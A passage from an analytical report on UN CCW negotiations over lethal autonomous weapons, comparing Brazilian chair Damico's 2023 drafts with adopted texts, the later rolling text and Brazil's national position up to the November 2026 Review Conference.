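Stop Killer Robots argues that this is weaker than existing law, since it lets states decide whether they need any limits. That slightly overstates the problem, because the same paragraph begins by requiring states to meet their obligations under international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, and a list of suggestions does not cancel those obligations. The draft also left room for discretion with the words "where appropriate". The adopted wording is firmer in one respect, since it says states should "limit" the targets, whereas under the draft it was enough to "control, limit, or otherwise affect" them.

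*Accountability.* The adopted report omits the draft's paragraph on the chain of command, the attribution of responsibility and the investigation of incidents. It keeps only the training of operators, which appears in the list of suggested limits. The report refers to the eleven guiding principles that the Group adopted in 2019, which already covered human responsibility, but the Group reached none of the new conclusions on accountability that Damico had expected in March.

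The Group also dropped Damico's description of the weapons and the paragraph that would have attached a summary of the discussions under his own responsibility.

The adopted report was stronger in one respect than Damico's draft, which had left out the term "human control". It recognises that control over these weapons is necessary to comply with international law, but does not specify who must exercise it or how. The report also kept his March suggestion of voluntary exchanges on legal reviews almost unchanged.

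### Hollow reports, useful drafts

Campaigners harshly criticised both outcomes. Stop Killer Robots called the CCW "a failed forum" in 2022 and the 2023 report "hollow". In *Road to nowhere*, Acheson (2022) called the convention the "least appropriate forum" for the subject. Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed the lack of a common purpose, consensus decision-making, the absence of deadlines, and threats to inclusivity. All of them wanted states to negotiate a treaty elsewhere.

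The adopted texts largely bear out the criticism of their content, but the critics saw value in Damico's drafts. Stop Killer Robots saw in the July 2022 draft "strong potential as the basis for a legally binding instrument", and the ICRC found "key areas of common ground for the GGE to build upon". Like Stop Killer Robots, the ICRC regretted the adopted conclusions, but it praised Damico's "tireless efforts". Its statement urged states to take concrete steps towards treaty negotiations but did not call on them to abandon the CCW. The two organisations differed over whether the Group could still adopt what the drafts contained.

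Several governments thought it could. When Palestine asked delegations in March 2023 to set aside their national interests, the United States replied that they should "trust the process". Later that year Australia told the UN General Assembly that the issues were complex, "but we have made important progress". Such statements rest on the argument that rules on autonomous weapons will achieve little unless the countries that build them take part. Acheson (2023) replies in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* that in most disarmament, concerned governments, campaigners and the Red Cross have made the law first, and the law has then influenced how states develop and use weapons.

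Both positions have some merit. Russia, China and the United States never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, and they could stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too. But the Group's reports do not bind them either. Until the CCW parties agree on a protocol, the choice is between a treaty that the main military powers may refuse to join and a text that they accept because it requires almost nothing of them.

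Article 36's explanation for the 2023 report is that Russia, China, India and the United States allowed "small approximations of substance" to keep the negotiations in Geneva, because more states might have moved them elsewhere if the Group had agreed on nothing. If so, the campaigners' calls to leave the CCW strengthened Damico's position inside it. The evidence is weak, however, because Article 36 infers the four states' motive from the result.

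### From his drafts to the rolling text

Damico's draft had also proposed a mandate for 2024, under which the Group would develop "a single set of measures" by consensus. The adopted report left the mandate to the annual meeting of the CCW parties in November 2023. Acheson expected that meeting to produce one "more or less, or exactly, like this year's", but the parties went further and told the Group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording was still on the agenda in September 2026, according to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the Group's session that month. "Elements of an instrument" is a more definite task than "measures". The phrase "without prejudging its nature" protects the states that oppose a treaty by leaving the legal form open, as Damico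 had in March.

Since 2024, the Group has worked on these elements under Robert in den Bosch in a draft known as the rolling text, which includes several of Damico's ideas. The GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) provides that states should conduct legal reviews and encourages them to exchange practices voluntarily, with nearly the same allowance for security and commercial secrets as in the 2023 report. States should also review changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects and engages targets. This addresses a question that Damico raised in his March speech and left open in his May draft.

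The rolling text also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" across the life cycle of the weapons. This is close to the "context-specific" human involvement of the March speech and to the language the Red Cross had welcomed in the July 2022 draft. Disputes over the phrase continued. According to a UN transcript of a later debate, Greece preferred the earlier wording but could accept "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, a clarification missing from the 2023 report.

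Accountability also returned to the text. In September 2026 Peru welcomed provisions that bar states from transferring accountability to machines and require them to operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. It also praised the requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability, and the measures against automation bias and unintended bias, all of which were in Damico's May draft. Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other qualities.

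The idea of banning the *development* of certain weapons has fared worst. Damico's proposed commitment of March 2023 covered development, but the corresponding rule in his May draft did not. In 2026 the rolling text contained a paragraph that, according to Chile, prohibited the manufacture of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. In den Bosch deleted it while working toward a compromise. Cuba said the paragraph had majority support, and the Philippines and New Zealand regretted its loss but were prepared to accept the package without it.

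These similarities do not prove that in den Bosch took the provisions from Damico, because both chairs drafted from the same governments' proposals and the Group's earlier conclusions. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) describes the rolling text as a collection of points "that many states have agreed on for some time now". The text's reception had changed more than its content. The day before the September 2026 session was due to end, Finland, Denmark and Bulgaria were ready to adopt the draft as it stood, India called it "very promising", and Cuba, one of the main critics of Damico's July 2022 draft, thought it close to the balance needed for consensus. Norway compared the compromise to a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it could not support a weaker text.

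## Brazil's national position compared with his statements

Brazil wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons before Damico came to Geneva. In 2018 it joined Austria and Chile in proposing that the CCW parties open negotiations on one. In August 2020 it set out its case in two working papers, which FUNAG, a foundation of the Brazilian foreign ministry, reprinted in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Alessandro Candeas, then director of the ministry's defence department, introduced them by stating that "Brazil favors a new protocol to the CCW".

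The first paper is a roadmap with four "paths", which Brazil called a "bottom-up" approach. States would share their national policies and best practices, a network of lawyers would look for gaps in the law, engineers and companies would discuss standards for artificial intelligence, and ministries would exchange military doctrines. These steps were meant to build enough confidence for states to agree on a protocol. Damico's March 2023 suggestion on legal reviews also puts voluntary exchanges before a common standard. He may have known the paper, but there is no evidence that he drew on it. The main difference is that Brazil named a protocol as the goal.

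Brazil also argued that states should not wait for the technology to mature. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were already in service when states agreed treaties on them, whereas autonomous weapons are still developing during negotiations. Brazil warned that negotiations would be irrelevant after certain thresholds. This argument is in some tension with the four paths, since networks and conferences take years and Brazil had written that there was no time for "long years hesitating".

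In 2021 Brazil worked mostly with Chile and Mexico. Reaching Critical Will's speaker lists show the three countries making joint statements on all five days of the Group's December session, while Brazil spoke alone only once. The CCW's review conference, which ended nine days after that session, gave the Group just ten more days of talks for 2022. Klare (2022) reports in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that the three countries responded with a joint statement that they would consider pursuing a binding treaty outside the CCW. Klare suggests the UN General Assembly as one possible route, because a majority can decide there. Damico became chair of the Group eight weeks after the conference.

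### Signatures while Brazil held the chair

Brazil did not sponsor the main treaty proposals of 2022 and 2023, although many other Latin American states did. Ten states, including Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Panama and Uruguay, submitted the July 2022 roadmap towards a new protocol. In 2023 the group submitted a revised draft protocol as working paper WP.6. UNODA lists fourteen sponsors for it, including nine Latin American states but not Brazil.

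Damico's chairmanship may explain Brazil's absence from both lists of sponsors. He had to compare the proposals impartially, and a Brazilian signature on one of them would have made his impartiality harder to believe. But this is only an inference, and it may not be the whole explanation. Chile and Mexico are also missing from both lists, although neither held the chair, and the sponsors had already formed a separate group in 2021, when Brazil was speaking with Chile and Mexico.

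Brazil's absence continued after Damico's term. In 2024, when in den Bosch chaired the Group, fourteen states sent a joint reply to the UN Secretary-General's request for views on autonomous weapons. Most had sponsored the draft protocol, and Chile had since joined them, but Brazil had not. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024) reproduces the replies, including one in which Argentina names Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic as later supporters of the draft. Brazil has not given a reason for staying out, though it may have disliked something in the text or hoped to assemble a wider coalition.

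Brazil was cautious in its own statements during this period. In October 2022 it told the General Assembly about the Group's meetings and agreed report, but did not call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In the same speech it demanded "a legally binding prohibition" on nuclear tests and hoped for a future binding instrument on outer space. Since Brazil was willing to seek treaties on other subjects, this omission is better evidence than the missing signatures that it was showing restraint while holding the chair.

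Brazil's political leaders did not show the same restraint. On 25 March 2023, two weeks after Damico's closing speech, the heads of state and government of the Ibero-American countries (the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of the Americas and Europe) issued a communiqué on autonomous weapons. They called for "the urgent negotiation of a legally binding international instrument" with prohibitions and regulations, and for meaningful human control. In 2024, Brazil and 21 other countries sent the communiqué to the Secretary-General as a joint reply.

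The Ibero-American leaders were echoing a communiqué from a Latin American and Caribbean conference held on 23 and 24 February 2023. Sri Lanka (2023) had quoted the February communiqué to Damico on 6 March, the opening day of his session. It is less certain that Brazil endorsed that text, because the leaders attributed it to "the delegates of the region" and did not list the countries. The summit communiqué is therefore safer evidence of Brazil's position.

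In Geneva in March 2023, Damico left the legal form of the rules open, while his government supported a binding treaty. The simplest explanation is that he was speaking as chair.

### From the 2023 vote to the 2026 proposal

Later in 2023 Brazil voted for a General Assembly resolution that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. Brazil explained that the CCW process "might benefit from fresher views coming from a wider audience". It did not want the Assembly to take over, however, and said states should wait for the CCW parties to set the Group's next mandate.

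In the same statement, Brazil described two camps. Governments that expected technology to outpace diplomacy wanted to move directly to a treaty, while others had ambitions to develop the weapons and wanted to understand them before accepting limits. Brazil did not place itself in either camp, although its 2020 roadmap clearly matches the first camp's position. Brazil also praised the Group for agreeing on "a framework combining prohibitions and regulations". That description is generous, because the only prohibition in the 2023 report repeated existing law. The published text does not name the speaker, so neither the praise nor the account of the two camps can be attributed to Damico.

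By September 2025, the year after Damico left Geneva, Brazil was openly organising support for negotiations. In its *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), Brazil spoke for 42 states, 39 of them parties to the CCW and three observers. These states considered the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" and were ready to begin negotiating within the CCW. Brazil later reported that it had drafted the statement with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland.

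In November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted nearly the same text as a working paper. This version had the support of 42 parties and two observers, so "42" can refer to two different lists. The new list added Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria and no longer included Malawi and Samoa.

The joint statement does not specify that the instrument should be legally binding, which made it easier for governments to sign before they had accepted a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) notes that some supporters of negotiations on the text had not explicitly endorsed a legal instrument. Brazil was clearer in its own November paper, where it repeated its commitment to "a legally-binding instrument".

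Brazil and twenty other states also co-sponsored a UN General Assembly draft resolution in October 2025. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations", again leaving the legal form open.

Support kept growing in 2026. At the Group's final session, which opened on 31 August, Brazil delivered an updated statement on behalf of 47 countries. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots, counted 76 states that had supported negotiations on the basis of the text, including a majority (70) of the parties to the CCW. States ended the session by agreeing on a document that could lead to rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). In October Brazil and six other states proposed that a draft protocol follow in 2027.

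### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group's mandate was expiring, so the CCW parties had to decide what to do next at their Seventh Review Conference. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted the supporters of a treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That would probably have been enough under majority voting, but the parties decided by consensus, so a few objections outweighed this support.

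The United States and other states opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to a swissinfo report quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Russia and Israel as opponents and describes the result as watered down. The talks ended in the early hours of 21 November after a night of negotiation.

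The parties agreed that the Group would continue drafting rules until 2028, but did not agree to negotiate a new protocol. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that they left the Group to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding. Brazil therefore got more drafting time, but not the treaty mandate it wanted or the 2027 timetable it had proposed.

Reactions to the decision depended on what people compared it with. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" and called it significant progress. If that wording is exact, the new mandate goes further than the previous one, under which the Group formulated only elements of an instrument. Stop Killer Robots considered the outcome the lowest common denominator. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate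 negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026).

The new arrangement may only have moved the dispute about legal form from the conference to the Group. If the Group must adopt its recommendation by consensus, the governments that opposed a treaty mandate in November can also block a recommendation for a treaty. They may be more willing to accept binding rules once they have seen the full text, particularly if the rules are weak. Leaving the form until last makes drafting easier, as it did for Damico, but a finished draft could still become a political declaration.

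### Human control

Brazil and Damico agreed on which weapons they were discussing. In its second paper of 2020, Brazil recommended a definition from SIPRI and the Red Cross that is nearly the same as the description in Damico's May 2023 draft.

Brazil's suggested addition described an "intelligent" weapon that learns to operate and makes decisions from experience as well as stored data. Brazil offered this as a more comprehensive definition, but if treated as a requirement, it would cover fewer weapons. The hypothetical radar-seeking munition, for example, has a fixed target profile and does not learn, so it fits the SIPRI and Red Cross definition but probably not Brazil's longer one.

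Brazil's position and Damico's statements differed more over what people must be able to do. Brazil wanted "human control" to be the basis of the Group's work and considered "human judgment" too subjective. It used "judgment" for commanders' decisions about where and how to deploy a weapon, and "control" for the weapon's operation, including switching between manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes. Brazil's example of a safeguard was a password that a supervisor must enter before the weapon becomes fully autonomous.

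This distinction matters when a weapon does something its commander did not intend. A commander might study the area carefully and make a reasonable decision to launch, but the weapon could still turn towards the wrong target. An operator with a working link might then be able to stop the attack. Brazil concluded that humans "must retain the ability to supervise, intervene and deactivate attack procedures". A radar munition without a radio would not meet this requirement, but it might have been acceptable under Damico's May draft, which included a "where feasible" exception.

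Brazil accepted that the degree of control depends on circumstances. It would allow weapons more autonomy in defence against missiles, where operators have little time to react, and require more human control in attacks, especially in populated areas. This is compatible with Damico's observation that human involvement is not a "binding, fixed concept". But Brazil wanted a protocol to contain a general duty to maintain meaningful human control, a term that the conclusions of Damico's draft did not use. In this respect his text was further from Brazil's position than the adopted 2023 report, which recognised that control was necessary.

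Brazil later accepted a compromise on the wording. The joint statement of 2025 welcomed growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Brazil called this concept pivotal in its November paper. Five years earlier Brazil had argued against relying on "judgement" because it was subjective, so accepting the combined phrase, which keeps "control", was a partial concession. In its own statement at the General Assembly in October 2025, Brazil still wanted all use of force to be under "meaningful human control and oversight".

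Brazil's position and Damico's statements are closer on accountability. Brazil argued in 2020 that a chain of command cannot hand over its legal duties to a machine, and that investigators must be able to trace the causal link between a person's conduct and a violation. Damico raised the same problem when he asked how autonomy might help people evade responsibility. His draft gave more practical detail on how states should prepare for investigations.

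### Legal form

In 2020 Brazil said that a protocol, besides requiring human control, might prohibit certain categories of weapons, establish ways to verify and enforce compliance, and have states meet regularly to update the rules as technology changed. The commitments Damico suggested in place of prohibitions would have covered some of the same conduct, but he did not specify whether they would be legally binding or how anyone would enforce them.

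Supporters of a treaty considered that omission serious. Sri Lanka told the March 2023 session that national commitments could build confidence but were an inadequate response to the risks. It also rejected the argument that existing law was enough, pointing out that the CCW parties had adopted a separate protocol on blinding lasers. The comparison shows that specific rules can still be useful where general ones exist, but it does not establish which rules autonomous weapons need.

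Damico's wording left room for a treaty, and Brazil adopted similar wording when it needed signatures in 2025. Brazil's position was therefore firmer in its national papers than in the texts it drafted for a coalition. Damico's statements are most fairly compared with the coalition texts, because there Brazil also had to write for governments that disagreed about the legal form. However, Brazil could state its own preference in a separate paper, while Damico, as chair, could not state a separate national position.

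### Forum

Brazil has usually preferred to negotiate inside the CCW, and its history with cluster munitions helps explain why. Governments that wanted to ban those weapons left the CCW talks and concluded a separate treaty through the Oslo Process, but Brazil stayed out. In 2023 it told the General Assembly that the parallel process had undermined the aim of strengthening the CCW. It also objected that the treaty still allowed munitions with sophisticated mechanisms, which only a few countries with advanced defence industries produce.

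Brazil had a similar concern about autonomous weapons, and in its 2020 roadmap it wanted rules that did not create inequalities between "haves" and "have nots". A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could again favour the countries that make advanced weapons, but so could a CCW protocol, since those countries can veto its text.

Brazil's statement with Chile and Mexico in December 2021 is the main exception to this preference. Its 2023 vote was a smaller departure, because Brazil wanted the General Assembly to contribute ideas while the CCW kept control of the negotiations. By 2025 it was again asking for negotiations "within the CCW".

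Damico is not known to have publicly supported another forum. As chair, he tried to make the Group productive enough that states would stay. This is consistent with Brazil's usual policy, but it was also his job. If the Group cannot agree on a recommendation by 2028, Brazil will have to decide again whether to pursue a treaty in another forum, as it was prepared to do in 2021.
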